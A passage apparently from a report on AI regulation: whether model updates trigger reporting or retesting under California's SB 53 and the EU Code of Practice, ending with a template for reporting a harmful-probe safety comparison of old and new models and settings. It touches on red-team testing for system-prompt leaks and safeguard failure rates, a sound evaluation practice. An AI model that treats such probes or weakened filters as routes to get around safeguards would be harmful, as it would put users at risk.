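California's SB 53 sets a much narrower test. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm ZwillGen, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. In that report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also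 summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An increase in leaked system prompts would normally fall well outside that definition.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides, so the same kind of update may require a new report at one company but not at another. The act's count of a model's training computation includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to an earlier model. This suggests that the legislators were thinking mainly of changes to weights, but it does not settle whether a weaker filter or a new system prompt could count as a substantial modification. The act requires a published justification only for material changes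 to the framework, so Ristea and Mavroudis are too broad when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification.

A separate California law also uses the phrase "substantial modification". According to CalMatters' bill summary, developers must post documentation about their training data before they make a substantially modified generative AI system available to Californians. This law covers many more systems, but the duty described in the summary is to publish documentation, not to test for safety.

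The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations.

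The Code requires three kinds of repeated assessment. Companies run light evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they define and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training computation, user access, the computation used to produce answers, or what the model can do in its environment. Companies also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again when the conditions for updating its safety report apply. They must update that report as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Finally, they reassess their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think it no longer works.

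The Code's examples of such a reason include safeguards that have become materially less effective and a model whose capabilities or propensities have materially changed. A weaker filter can therefore matter under the Code even when the weights are the same. In the two-by-two example, returning the new model to the old settings would raise its failure rate from 5 to 9 percent without any retraining. But reassessing the framework means reviewing the company's procedures and whether it follows them, which need not include repeating any particular probe. The Code also lets companies rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Testers who need to know whether a particular system still prevents leaks should therefore set their own, much lower, threshold for retesting.

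### A template for reporting the result

A report can be short if it states the comparison precisely and lists what the tester could not control. The entries below use the figures from the two-by-two example, with 1,000 probes and one run per combination:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | With settings held equal, does the new model fail more often than the old one? |
| Systems | Both model names as sent and as returned; API; region; account tier |
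| Date and order | All four combinations on one day, mixed in random order |
| Settings | Full text and values of the old and new settings; a list of anything hidden |
| Probes | 1,000 harmful requests, 200 of them unpublished, and a matching harmless set |
| Scoring | Rule fixed in advance; one judge version; sample checked by hand in every combination |
| Exclusions | Technical errors removed from all combinations; filter blocks listed separately |
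| Failure rates | Old model: 4% with old settings, 3% with new. New model: 9% with old settings, 5% with new |
| Effects, with 95% intervals | Model +3.5 points (2.5 to 4.5); settings −2.5 (−3.5 to −1.5); interaction −3 (−5 to −1) |
| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests declined in each of the four combinations |
| Earlier round | Old model with old settings: 2% then, rescored with the current judge; 4% now |
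| Conclusion | The new model fails more often under both sets of settings, and the new settings hide most of the rise |
| Limits | Applies to these probes through the API on this date; does not show which of the new settings helped |
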